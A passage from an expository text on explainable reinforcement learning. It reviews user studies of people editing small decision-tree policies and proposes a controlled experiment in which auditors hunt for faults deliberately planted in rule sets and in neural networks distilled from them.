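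Editing didn't help everyone, and it didn't help right away. In the first kitchen, the editing group's average score fell after the first round and then recovered, although the change over the four rounds was not significant. In the second kitchen, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more. Ratings of the editing software's ease of use averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, so some people found it easy to use and others found it very difficult.

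This is better evidence than the developers' own repairs, because the participants hadn't built the policy. But the trees were tiny, with two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other, so there was little to read. Participants also played with their partner before each edit and could see what it did wrong. The experiment shows that some people can improve a small policy after watching it work, but not that they can find a hidden fault by reading.

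### A test with planted faults

A direct test would ask people to find faults that the researchers had planted. It could work as follows:

1. Write rule sets for a small task and put a fault in some of them, such as a dangerous action in a rare combination of conditions. Leave the others without a fault.
2. Train a neural network to copy each rule set until the two choose the same action in every possible state.
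3. Give each auditor one policy, without saying whether it has a fault.
4. Let all auditors run their policy in a simulator. Show some of them the rules, and give the others the network with the best available attribution tools.
5. Compare how many faults each group finds, how often it reports a fault that isn't there, and how long it takes.

The second step makes the rules and the network behave identically and earn the same return, so any difference between the groups would have to come from what the auditors could see. The policies without faults are needed because an auditor who rejected every policy would otherwise get a perfect score. They would also show whether auditors tend to approve whatever they are given, as participants did in the first capture-the-flag experiment.

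The experiment would need more people than most studies of readable policies have had. Suppose that 60% of the auditors who read the rules find the fault, compared with 30% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference, researchers would need about 42 auditors in each group and would have to give every auditor a faulty policy. They would also have to repeat the test on larger policies, because readers who find every fault in a policy with five rules may find none in a policy with 500.

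It is unclear whether anyone had run such an experiment by December 2026, but several projects include parts of it. Amitai and colleagues had students investigate a simulated car with a planted fault, but the students knew it was faulty and none of them had rules to read. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training several agents on different rewards and testing whether explanations help people work out each agent's goal. This would test whether people can recognise an agent with the wrong goal, such as SYMPOL's wall-follower. The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026 also uses faulty policies, but AI coding agents repair them instead of people.
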